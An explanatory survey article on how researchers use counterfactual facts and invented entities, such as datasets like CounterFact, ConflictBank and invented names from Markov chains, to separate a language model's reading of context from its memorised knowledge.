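# Counterfactual facts and invented entities as controls for prior knowledge in probing language models

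## What is being removed, and what are the two ways of removing it?

Large language models answer factual questions from two sources. One is the context, the text in the prompt that supplies a fact. The other is parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights alone. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. For example, a model can place the Eiffel Tower in Paris without being given any document. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes the roles of the two sources as ambiguous and opaque.

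This ambiguity complicates any use of factual questions to test something other than memory. A researcher may want to know whether a model understood a passage, learned a fact in later training, or carries that fact in its internal state at some point in the computation. A correct answer is evidence for any of these only if the model would not have given it anyway. There are two common ways to arrange this. One is to assign a false attribute to something the model knows, as in a text that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The other is to assign an attribute to something invented, such as a people called the Zogloxians.

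Both methods remove only part of what a model has learned. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge tied to named entities (Barack Obama was US president from 2009 to 2017) from domain-general knowledge, such as arithmetic or the concept of an election. Only the first kind interferes with probing. A model has to know what fighting for a right involves before it can answer any question about who fought for which right, and both methods leave that understanding in place.

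### Facts, activations and read-outs

Most of this research represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) abbreviates this to (*s*, *r*, *o*). The subject is an entity, and the object is the attribute the fact assigns to it. A test item supplies *s* and *r*, for instance in the unfinished sentence "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and the model has to produce *o*.

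To process such a sentence, a model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. This vector is an activation. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token *i* at layer *l*, a standard model builds it up as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the attention mechanism gathers from this token and the ones before it, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that processes only this token. Attention can bring in a fact from an earlier sentence of the prompt, and the feed-forward network can add an association stored in its weights. Both contributions go into the same sum, and nothing in the resulting vector marks which part came from where.

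A read-out is any method that turns a model's activations into a statement about what the model represents. The target model is the model under study. Some papers, including *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), call it the "subject model", which is easy to confuse with the subject of a triple. The simplest common read-out is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A probe gives information only about the property it was trained to predict.

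A more flexible tool is the verbalizer, a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent example. The researcher runs the target model on a text, the target prompt, and saves the activations from one layer. The oracle gets a second prompt, the oracle prompt, which contains a row of placeholder tokens and an ordinary question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder, the researcher rescales a saved vector to the length of the oracle's own activation and adds it to that activation. The oracle then answers in plain language. Because the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, it has a great deal of parametric knowledge of its own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) bases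 its critique of verbalizers on this point.

### Four routes to a right answer

A model can produce the right object by reading the context, recalling the fact from its weights, or guessing from only the name or the wording of the question.

A guess from the name relies on a name association, an attribute that the look or sound of a name suggests to someone who knows nothing about its bearer. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) illustrate this in *E-BERT* with a quiz contestant who claims to know many facts. The contestant correctly says that the actor Jean Marais's native language is French, but could have guessed this because Jean is a typical French name. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant says Italian. This gives a score of 50 per cent, though the contestant may know nothing about either man. In some items the name contains the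 answer, as when the question is who makes the Apple Watch. The problem also occurs in other languages. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) lists "absent yet predictable" facts in more than a dozen languages, including that Jean-Baptiste Say's mother tongue was French.

The remaining route is to guess a common answer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with London only because London often appears with "was born in" in the training text. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, isolate this route by blanking out the subject, so the model has only the wording of the question to go on. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) considers the crudest version, which is to answer every query with the most likely label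 (in that paper, "Christian").

The guess floor is the accuracy a model can reach using only name associations and common answers. It depends on the test as much as on the model. If 30 of the 100 people in a test set come from France, answering "France" every time scores 30 per cent. A model that also guesses the countries of 20 others correctly from their names scores 50 per cent, without knowing any facts about the people in the set.

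Saynova and colleagues list routes similar to these, but their prompts contain no context, so they leave out reading. They separate exact recall from "heuristics", which cover confident answers that rely on a name or a phrase, and from "guesswork", where the model gives an answer of the right type but changes it when the question is rephrased. Their fourth category is ordinary text generation with no fact in it. They therefore distinguish heuristics from guesswork by how consistent the answer is. For choosing test items, the source of the clue matters more, because a telling name and a common answer need different fixes, namely changing the name and balancing the answers.

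A correct answer to a reading question may not show how the model reached it. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, give the context "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights" and ask what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. This is a supported item, meaning that the stated fact agrees with the model's parametric knowledge. A model that answers "women's rights" may have taken the words from the context, or recalled that Wollstonecraft wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. It may also have guessed from the name, since Mary is a woman's name, or from the question, since people who fight for something often fight for rights. Even a perfect score on a thousand such items would not distinguish these four explanations. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, make a similar point about a model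 that reads a factual description of Paris and then locates the Eiffel Tower correctly. They add that the answer may come from a mixture of recall and reading, in which case it has no single source.

### The two designs

The context of a supported item states a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) that agrees with the model's parametric knowledge. A researcher can remove that agreement by replacing either the object or the subject. Replacing the object with *o\**, which is false of *s*, gives a counterfactual item (*s*, *r*, *o\**). Replacing the subject with *s\**, an entity invented for the test, gives a novel-entity item (*s\**, *r*, *o*). Basmov and colleagues write the Wollstonecraft question in all three forms, which they call supported, contradicting and imaginary.

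| Form | Context | Question | Answer in the context | Answer in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? | women's rights | women's rights |
| Counterfactual | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? | immigrants' rights | women's rights |
| Novel-entity | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | What did the Zogloxians fight for? | women's rights | none |

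A counterfactual item leaves the model's prior knowledge about Wollstonecraft intact but gives it a passage that contradicts that knowledge, so the model's answer suggests which source it used. Longpre and colleagues replaced Germany with Taiwan in a passage on the American declaration of war in April 1917. A model that names Taiwan as the enemy presumably took the answer from the passage, while one that names Germany did not use the passage.

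Counterfactual items create a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between the context and the model's parametric knowledge, which makes some answers hard to interpret. Monea and colleagues treat any answer other than the one in the context as a sign that the model failed to integrate the context. Basmov and colleagues allow that the model may have understood the sentence and still answered from its weights. The output is the same in both cases, so a counterfactual item is better evidence when the model follows the context than when it does not.

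A true context can also conflict with what a model has stored. In an example that Basmov and colleagues take from earlier work, the context names Elon Musk as the chief executive of Twitter, but the model answers "Jack Dorsey". The text is newer than the model's training. Whether an item is supported therefore depends on the model, since the same sentence can agree with one model's knowledge and contradict another's.

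The novel-entity item does close the recall route, because the model has no stored fact about the Zogloxians to retrieve or for the context to contradict. But the invented name also lacks the associations that surround a real one, and errors become less informative. Answering "women's rights" to the counterfactual Wollstonecraft item suggests recall from the weights, whereas a wrong answer about the Zogloxians could have many sources. The guessing routes also stay open, because women's rights are a real cause and a fairly likely thing for anyone to have fought for.

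### How familiar is the name, and how familiar is the attribute?

A researcher who builds a counterfactual or novel-entity item chooses both how familiar the entity is to the model and how familiar the attribute is. Four combinations matter most. For each, the right-hand column of the table shows what could still lead a model to give the stated answer if it had never been told the fact.

| Entity | Attribute | Example | What could still produce the stated answer |
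|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name | False but real | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome (Monea and colleagues) | A common answer; recall and the name both favour Paris |
| Ordinary invented person | Real, shuffled | Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing (Li and colleagues) | A common answer; the name favours another country |
| Nonsense name | Real | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights (Basmov and colleagues) | A common answer; the name offers little |
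| Nonsense name | Nonsense | Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria (Li and colleagues) | Practically nothing |

In the unshuffled version of the data, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and his favourite sport is cricket. He is invented, so there is nothing to recall about him, but the name alone would lead most people to both answers. Inventing an entity rules out recall but can still leave the answers guessable from the name. Shuffling the attributes among the invented people breaks that link, though it also brings back a weak form of conflict, because the name is associated with one country and the stated fact is another. The name itself is not new to the model, since many real people are called Mohammad Aziz. Li and colleagues rely on it being unlikely that any training text described one of them with this set of six attributes.

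Shuffled attributes are still real ones, and as Li and colleagues observe, a model can guess some of them correctly by choosing the most common. Invented countries such as Veloria and invented sports such as zephyrball prevent this. However, the correct answer is then a word the model has rarely or never produced, so a failure may reflect trouble with the word rather than the absence of the fact.

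The rows are also closer to points on a scale than to separate categories. Gu and colleagues rename Geoffrey Hinton as Caleb Ardent and Toronto as Metrovale. Neither new name refers to a known entity, but Caleb Ardent is recognisably a person and Metrovale a city, so an item built from them falls between the ordinary and the nonsensical on both counts.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

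In the Wollstonecraft items, the fact is in the context. Basmov and colleagues call this text-grounded prompting, as opposed to parametric prompting, where the model has to answer from its weights. A researcher can also put the test fact into the weights, usually by fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of texts. The question then comes with no context. Recalling a trained fact this way is called out-of-context reasoning, a term that *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) traces to work from 2023. The same material can be used with both methods. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes experiments that give models datasets kept separate from pretraining knowledge, either in context or through fine-tuning.

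Researchers can put the facts in any row of the grid into a model's weights instead of its context. Meng and colleagues collect false facts about known subjects, such as that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine, and edit the weights directly to add them. Li and colleagues fine-tune on biographies of invented people and interviews with them. Because the model then has no context to read, the test measures recall, which would contaminate a test of reading. Once the false fact about Curie has been successfully added, it is also parametric knowledge. If it clashes with what the model learned earlier, both sides of the clash are in the weights. The term "knowledge conflict" fits this case poorly, because it describes a clash in which one side is text in the context.

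Where a fact is placed determines whether a test of a read-out can show anything about the target model beyond its input. Read-outs are meant to provide privileged information, which is in the target model's internals and can't be obtained from the input text. Suppose the target prompt contains the sentence about the Zogloxians, and a verbalizer outputs that they fought for women's rights. This can't be recall, but the verbalizer may only have recovered the sentence from the activations, and anyone could have read it in the prompt. To test for privileged information, the fact has to be in the target model's weights and missing from the target prompt, as in the auditing tasks of Karvonen and colleagues. It also has to be missing from the verbalizer's own weights, so Li and colleagues made up the people in their PersonaQA dataset and first trained only the target model on them.

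## How are counterfactual items about known entities built, and what do they hold fixed?

Many counterfactual items follow one of two designs. Longpre and colleagues developed entity substitution, which takes an existing question and its passage and replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage. They applied this procedure to two question-answering datasets, Natural Questions and NewsQA. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each of which assigns a false object to a real subject in a single sentence. They designed it to test edits to a model's weights, but other researchers have since put its false sentences into prompts.

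To build a counterfactual item, a researcher checks that the model knows the true fact, chooses a false object, inserts it into a text, and scores the false object against the true one.

### Checking that the model knows the fact

*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) points out that an altered passage is sure to conflict with a model's knowledge only if the model knows the original fact.

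Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly before the swap. But the model had the original passage in its prompt, so it could have taken the answer from it. CounterFact has no such filter. For a separate experiment on where GPT-2 XL stores facts, Meng and colleagues did select 1,000 facts the model knew. They let it continue a prompt freely and kept the cases where it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. Even for these facts, the model gave the correct object's token an average probability of only 27 per cent, so "knowing" a fact here means meeting a criterion the researcher chose.

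Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, use a stricter check. They ask the model each question without any context and have it write an answer and a short supporting passage. An entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text follows from another, then checks that the passage supports the answer. They then show the model its own passage, ask again, and drop the item if the answer changes. Vicuna-33B changed its answer in 16.6 per cent of cases and Llama 2 70B in 2.3 per cent. Of 14,267 starting questions, 9,544 passed all the checks for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B.

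Xie and colleagues also keep questions that the model answers wrongly, because mistaken beliefs are stored in the weights too. In one example, the model names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage names Otto Preminger, the real producer. Such items are reasonable for studying how models respond to disagreement, but they are not counterfactual, because the passage's answer is true. The model may have seen that answer in training, so recall could help produce it.

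Comparing several models is harder because they have learned different facts. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) describes a filter that keeps an item only if every model in the comparison passes a test of the fact when given no conflicting evidence. All the models are then tested on the same items, but the set shrinks to facts that even the weakest model has learned.

### Choosing the false object

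Longpre and colleagues use software to sort answers into people, dates, numbers, organisations and locations. Their standard version replaces each answer with a random one of the same type from the same dataset. They also tried replacements of a chosen popularity, replacements of the wrong type, and aliases, which change the wording but not the fact. The table shows how each replacement rule changes a passage about who guards the gates of heaven. The percentages come from human ratings of 80 to 100 examples per rule, so differences of a few points mean little.

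| Rule | Replacement for Saint Peter | Rated fluent | Reader picked the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Same type, same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Same type, chosen popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Different type | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |

The last column gives a useful ceiling for model accuracy. If people reading an altered passage find the intended answer only 82 per cent of the time, a model that misses some of the same items is not necessarily answering from memory.

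Five types are also very coarse, and one altered passage claims that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". Meng and colleagues instead choose the false object from those that occur with the same relation, so a sentence about which sport LeBron James plays gets another sport. Substituting within a relation can still produce an unbelievable item. Xie and colleagues use this method too, and one of their items makes Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France.

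The false object should also be incompatible with the true one, so the relation must allow only one correct answer. In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replace the Primetime Emmy that Anne Hathaway won with a Hugo Award, a science fiction prize. An actress could win both, so a model that answers "Primetime Emmy" after reading about the Hugo has not used the passage, but its answer does not contradict the passage either.

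### Changing one word or writing a passage

Replacing only the answer in a passage leaves the rest of the text as evidence for the original fact. In an example from Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." when given a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. They suggest that the surrounding words lead the model back to the original answer, and that the incoherence makes the change easy to detect.

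Their alternative is counter-memory, a passage that ChatGPT writes from scratch to support the false answer. The one about Néma cites the French government's website and places the royal palace in the town. Models that had often kept their original answer after a word swap mostly gave the false one when given these passages. When the prompt contained two such passages and none supporting the original answer, ChatGPT kept its original answer in 3.7 per cent of the cases where it gave either the original or the false answer, and GPT-4 in 8.9 per cent.

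Xie and colleagues attribute this change to coherence, but a newly written passage also adds supporting details and is often longer. In another of their experiments, the prompt contained one passage for each answer, and ChatGPT chose the false answer 56.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 18.8 per cent when they cut the false answer's passage down to the bare answer. Cutting the other passage in the same way barely changed the result. The amount of supporting text therefore matters a great deal for a false claim, and comparing swapped passages with written ones can't separate this effect from that of coherence.

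ConflictBank applies the same approach on a much larger scale. Su and colleagues start from 2,863,205 facts in Wikidata, a public database, and have Llama 3 70B write passages in the style of an encyclopedia, a news report or a book. They remove refusals, passages that do not support their claim, and, for the question set, pairs that do not contradict each other. This leaves 553,117 questions and 7,453,853 claim-passage pairs, about a quarter of which are for the true facts.

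Each question has three kinds of conflicting passage. In the "misinformation" passage for Hathaway, the actress has won a Hugo for her first novel. In the "temporal" passage, she wins it in April 2033, and the "semantic" passage is about an American writer also named Anne Hathaway. With only the conflicting passage in the prompt, Llama 2 70B kept the original answer in 9.45 per cent of misinformation cases, 7.77 per cent of temporal cases and 3.73 per cent of semantic cases, again counting only answers that matched one side or the other. Su and colleagues conclude that subtle conflicts disrupt models more than plain errors do. A simpler explanation is that the temporal and semantic passages conflict less with the model's training data, since a prize in 2033 contradicts nothing in it and the writer is in effect an invented person with a famous name.

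The model that writes the passages can also include real facts from its training that conflict with the counterfactual. Su and colleagues found a passage that was meant to place the engineer Daniel Rousse at the Technical University of Liberec but also mentioned his real employer, the École de technologie supérieure. This was the only ambiguous case in a human check of 200 examples, so the problem seems rare.

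More recent instructions for writing such passages try to control their style. The prompt in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) requires the same number of statements as the original evidence, in the same tone, and forbids contradicting it by simply adding "not". *Task Matters* (2025) varies the plausibility of its contradictions. The more plausible ones come from alternative answers and passages already in the source dataset, and an editing model then rewrites these passages to be less believable while keeping the contradiction.

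Neither kind of item closely resembles the text that a search engine returns. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared CounterFact and the passages of Xie and colleagues with web pages retrieved for real fact-checking claims. The CounterFact texts were much shorter, often repeated the claim word for word, and were harder for the models to predict. They contradicted the answer that Llama 3.1 8B gave without context in 97 per cent of the supporting cases, whereas conflicts were less common in the web text. A high rate of conflict is useful in a test of reading, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how often a model would ignore an ordinary document.

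### Scoring the false object against the true one

Longpre and colleagues sort each answer to an altered passage as the original answer, the substitute or something else. If $p_o$ and $p_s$ are the shares of original and substitute answers, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio excludes all other answers. A model that gives the original answer 10 per cent of the time, the substitute 10 per cent, and something else 80 per cent therefore has the same ratio as one that gives the original half the time and the substitute half the time. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of the excluded answers from their standard version and found that almost half were inventions that appeared nowhere in the passage. Another fifth were variants of the original or the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which were missed because the scoring rule required an exact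 match. Xie and colleagues avoid the matching problem by offering the two answers and "uncertain" as multiple-choice options.

The ratio is also hard to interpret if the check on prior knowledge was weak. For one model that Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned, it was 29.5 per cent on questions from the training data but 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers did not occur in that data. The low figure could mean that the model followed the passage rather than its memory, or that it had never learned the original answer and took its answer from the passage both before and after the substitution.

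CounterFact compares probabilities, so the model doesn't have to produce either answer. Writing *o* for the true object and *o\** for the false one, its two basic scores are

$$\text{Efficacy Score} = \text{share of records with } P(o^*) > P(o)$$

$$\text{Efficacy Magnitude} = \text{mean of } P(o^*) - P(o)$$

The Paraphrase Score repeats the first comparison with two rewordings of each prompt. The Neighborhood Score uses ten other subjects that share the true object, such as the Louvre for an item about the Eiffel Tower, and counts how often the true object still has a higher probability than the false one. This score drops if a method makes the model favour the false city for everything in Paris. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the Efficacy, Paraphrase and Neighborhood Scores, so one very low score pulls it down sharply.

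These scores should be compared with a baseline. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2 per cent of the test records, and the larger GPT-J did so in 16.3 per cent. On average, GPT-2 XL gave the true object a probability only 4.8 percentage points higher than the false one. An Efficacy Score of 22 per cent would therefore show no effect on that model. A researcher who puts the false sentences in a prompt should first make the same comparison without them.

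### What the design controls

The main advantage of a counterfactual item is that it changes only the object. The supported and counterfactual items otherwise share the same sentence, including the name, so the name's tokens and its familiarity to the model stay fixed. The name therefore can't explain any difference in the model's activations between the two texts, whereas it could if an invented name had replaced it.

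Recall also works against the scored answer. Guessing a common answer remains possible, which is another reason to measure the baseline.

Newly written passages hold less fixed, because they keep the subject and the question but change almost every other word. Comparing a counter-memory passage with an ordinary encyclopedia article would mix the effect of the false fact with differences in length and style. Su and colleagues reduce this problem by having the same model write passages for the true facts too.

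False objects also vary in how familiar they are. Longpre and colleagues found that their model adopted popular substitutes more readily than obscure ones on questions close to its training data. An apparent difference in how a model reads the context may therefore partly reflect how familiar the new answer is.

### What the design leaves open

The true fact is still in the model's weights and competes with the false one. Studies of individual attention heads and of Fakepedia, a later dataset of false passages, trace this competition inside the model. Related facts also favor the true answer. A passage can say that a country's capital is a different city, but the model still stores the locations of the parliament, the embassies and the monuments.

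The model may also detect that the statement is false, and keeping the original answer can then be sensible. Longpre and colleagues tested questions from the training data after replacing a number or date in the passage with a name or place. Their model gave the original answer at least 83 per cent of the time, excluding answers that matched neither the original nor the replacement. They note that a model may have good reason not to rely on such a passage.

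This makes comparisons between small and large models risky. Longpre and colleagues found that the memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from below 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues also found that larger models were more likely to keep their original answers after word swaps, and suggest that these models are more sensitive to incoherence. Su and colleagues, who gave models one written passage supporting each side, found the reverse, with the ratio falling from 77 per cent in the smallest Llama 2 model to 65 per cent in the largest. The two set-ups differ in more than the style of the text, but neither supports a general claim that larger models follow the text they are given less faithfully.

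Finally, the items cover only facts the model has learned, which favours famous entities. Xie and colleagues found that popularity also affects the outcome. When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its original answer and one supporting a conflicting answer, it kept the original about 80 per cent of the time on the most popular questions, well above its average. Results from these items may not hold for obscure people about whom the model has learned little.

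### Two datasets with opposite answers

*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026), a reproduction study, shows how much these choices can affect a conclusion. It examined two datasets that had been used to test whether context can override facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, as easily as facts that stay fixed. The original DYNAMICQA study found changing facts harder to override, while the original MULAN study found them easier.

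The datasets are built differently at nearly every step. DYNAMICQA pairs 5,689 questions with Wikipedia passages in which a substitute replaces the true answer. It classifies facts as changing or fixed by how often Wikipedia editors altered them. MULAN has 49,142 facts from Wikidata, classifies them by relation and number of recorded answers, and states the false fact in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". Its test of updating uses only facts about which the model answers correctly and with high confidence.

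They also measure success differently. MULAN counts how often the model's answer exactly matches the false object. For DYNAMICQA, the researchers sample several answers with and without the passage and group them by meaning. If there are *R* groups without the passage and *U* groups with it, the Coherent Persuasion score of a context *c* is

$$CP(c) = \frac{1}{R \times U}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U} KL(p_r, p_u)$$

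Here $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the average output probabilities in a group, and *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A high score means the passage changed the model's output a lot, though not necessarily towards the answer in the passage.

Dey and colleagues repeated both studies and confirmed both findings, then applied each measure to the other dataset. To use DYNAMICQA's measure on MULAN, they had a model write full passages to replace the "Imagine that" sentences. Changing facts were still easier to override: Llama 2 Chat scored 7.1 on changing facts and 6.0 on fixed facts with a single answer. With MULAN's measure on DYNAMICQA, changing facts were harder to override in three of the four models tested. Llama 2 Chat's success rate was 27 per cent on changing facts and 44 per cent on fixed ones. Whether changing facts were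 easier or harder to override therefore depended mostly on the dataset, not the measure.

Dey and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to how DYNAMICQA identifies changing facts. Of its 2,495 supposedly changing facts, 1,369 have an edit count of two, only one more than the fixed facts have. Some concern relations that cannot change, such as who directed a film, where an edit is more likely to be a correction. The models' prior knowledge may also contribute. Without a passage, Llama 2 Chat correctly answered only 23 per cent of DYNAMICQA's fixed questions and 18 per cent of its changing ones, so most of the altered passages did not contradict a true fact that the model could state.

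MULAN's result was not stable either. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, changing facts were clearly easier to update than fixed facts with one answer only in the middle size, by 47 to 38 per cent. In the smallest and largest, the difference was less than one percentage point. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether context reliably resolves conflicts over changing facts.

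## How are entities invented, and how can their novelty be checked?

A novel-entity item requires a name that is new to the model, but made-up names often already exist or contain clues to the answer.

### Replacing names with markers

The older practice was to remove names entirely. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) built reading tests from about 310,000 articles from the CNN and Daily Mail websites. They turned the bullet-point summaries that both sites add to their articles into questions by blanking out one entity at a time. But a program could fill some blanks without the article. For example, the X in "Could Saccharin help beat X?" is almost certainly cancer, because the Daily Mail writes so often about beating it.

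Their remedy uses software to work out which expressions in an article refer to the same entity, so that "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" count as one. The software then replaces each entity with a marker, such as ent212 for Clarkson and ent381 for the BBC. It shuffles the markers every time it loads the article, since a model could otherwise learn facts about a marker during training. The answer to a question about which producer will not press charges becomes ent193, which a model can identify only from the article.

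Replacing names with markers makes some questions unfair. In one article, the software failed to link "Kate Middleton" with "The Duchess of Cambridge", so the same woman had two markers and only one counted as correct. In another, the question asked where a car bomb had exploded, and without names readers couldn't tell whether the answer should be the city or the province. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) notes that some questions become very difficult or impossible even for people.

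A marker may also fail to hide a famous person. One article replaces Chuck Norris's name with ent164 but still describes a martial-arts star born on 10 March 1940, and repeats the joke that he counted to infinity twice. This probably mattered little for Hermann and colleagues, who trained their networks on the news articles rather than the whole web, but a current language model could well recognise him.

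### Writing new names

A researcher who needs only a few names can make them up by hand, as Basmov and colleagues did with the Zogloxians. Larger sets need software. *HalluLens* (2025), a test of whether models make things up, mixes parts of real animal, plant and medicine names to produce names like "Penapis lusitanica". *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used recombination to make more than 60,000 terms and entities. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the new word. For events, creative works and places, it joined a common phrase such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner". Two human raters found the results about as plausible as rare real names, but rated the invented events, works and places as less specific.

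A language model can also invent the names. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 propose a replacement for every named entity in 100 Wikipedia introductions. The names had to be pronounceable, of the right type and consistent with each other, so an invented country and its people had matching names. Dates and numbers also changed, under rules that kept the passage coherent. For example, the new numbers of dead and injured had to add up to the new casualty total. Human annotators spent about 200 hours checking the drafts and had to correct almost half of the questions and answers.

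In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) told a language model to replace real people with invented ones of matching background, so the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper got an Australian-sounding substitute. This keeps the real and invented names similar in style, which is useful when comparing them. But the invented name also keeps associations such as nationality, which is a drawback if the question asks where the person was born.

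### Sampling names from a Markov chain

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, needed statements that a model could not have learned to be either true or false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They generated the names with a Markov chain, a procedure that chooses each step at random using only the current state. Here the states are short pieces of real names. The program cuts every name on a list into overlapping pieces of *n* letters and counts which piece follows which. The probability of moving from piece *i* to piece *j* is

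$$T(j \mid i) = \frac{\text{count}(i \to j)}{\sum_x \text{count}(i \to x)}$$

Suppose the list has only three cities and *n* is 2. With # for the edge of a name, the pieces are:

| Name | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Riga | #r, ri, ig, ga, a# |
| Lima | #l, li, im, ma, a# |
| Rimini | #r, ri, im, mi, in, ni, i# |

Two of the three names begin with #r, so the program starts there with probability 2/3. The next piece is always "ri". After "ri", the list has "ig" once and "im" once, so each has probability 1/2. If the program picks "im", it can continue with "ma", as in Lima, or "mi", as in Rimini, again with probability 1/2 each. "Ma" leads only to the end of the name. The result is Rima, with probability

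$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The only other new name this list can produce is Limini, also with probability 1/6. The rest of the time, the program returns one of the three cities it started from. With three-letter pieces, it would return only those cities. Longer pieces give more natural names but copy the originals more often, so they need a longer list. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used three-letter pieces for most names and two-letter pieces for countries.

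Rima is also a river in Nigeria. The method produces plausible names, but their novelty needs a separate check.

### Searching for the name

To check that their invented names were new, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad first compared the cities and countries with GeoNames, a geographical database, and the diseases with their own list of real ones. They then searched Google for each remaining name and dropped any that differed from a real name by only a letter or two.

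| Type of name | Generated | Left after the first check | Left after web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Country | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drug | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Disease | 200 | 181 | 131 |

More than half of the city names failed the check, though many would have passed a weaker one. Saynova and colleagues took names from a fantasy name generator and searched for them in Wikidata, but they could detect only exact matches.

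Checks can also introduce a bias. For drugs, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's first stage of checking used a program that recognises chemical names in medical text. They removed every invented name that the program marked as a chemical, but kept only the real drug names that it did mark. A classifier can therefore separate the real drugs from the invented ones by the look of the name alone, without any information about what the drugs treat.

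### Counting the name in a training corpus

Searching the training text itself gives better evidence that a name is new. Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a public corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, for each of their invented names and kept only those with no exact match in any of four capitalisation styles.

Srinivas and colleagues could go further because they studied the Pythia models, which were trained only on a public corpus called The Pile. Their title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker is as informative as possible without going beyond what they know. For example, someone unsure where Allan Peiper was born might say only "somewhere in Australia". To test whether models do the same, the researchers needed people, companies and products that were absent from Pythia's training data. They sampled 1,000 names for each of eight relations, half real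 and half synthetic, and counted how often each name appeared in The Pile.

| Part of The Pile | Real names, median count | Synthetic names, median count |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 112 to 1,989, depending on the relation | 0 to 2, depending on the relation |
| Validation | 0 to 2, depending on the relation | 0 for every relation |

The gap is large, but the synthetic names are not all new. A median of 2 means at least half of the sampled names for that relation appeared twice or more, and even where the median is 0, many names may have appeared. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge this contamination, and they checked only a sample. A researcher with access to the corpus could search it for every name and discard those that occur.

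### Asking the untrained model

Another option is to ask the model about the entities before it has seen the test material. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) give a model an unfinished text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as endings. In the unmodified Qwen3-14B, the average probability of "real" was 87 percentage points higher for real entities than for made-up ones.

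However, it was also 85 points higher for real entities than for famous fictional ones. Harry Potter scored 1 per cent, although the model has certainly learned a lot about him. The question tests whether something exists, so a low score can't show that the model has no stored facts about it. Plausible inventions can also score quite high. The invented entities that Nutter and colleagues were about to teach the models averaged 25 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 38.5 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B.

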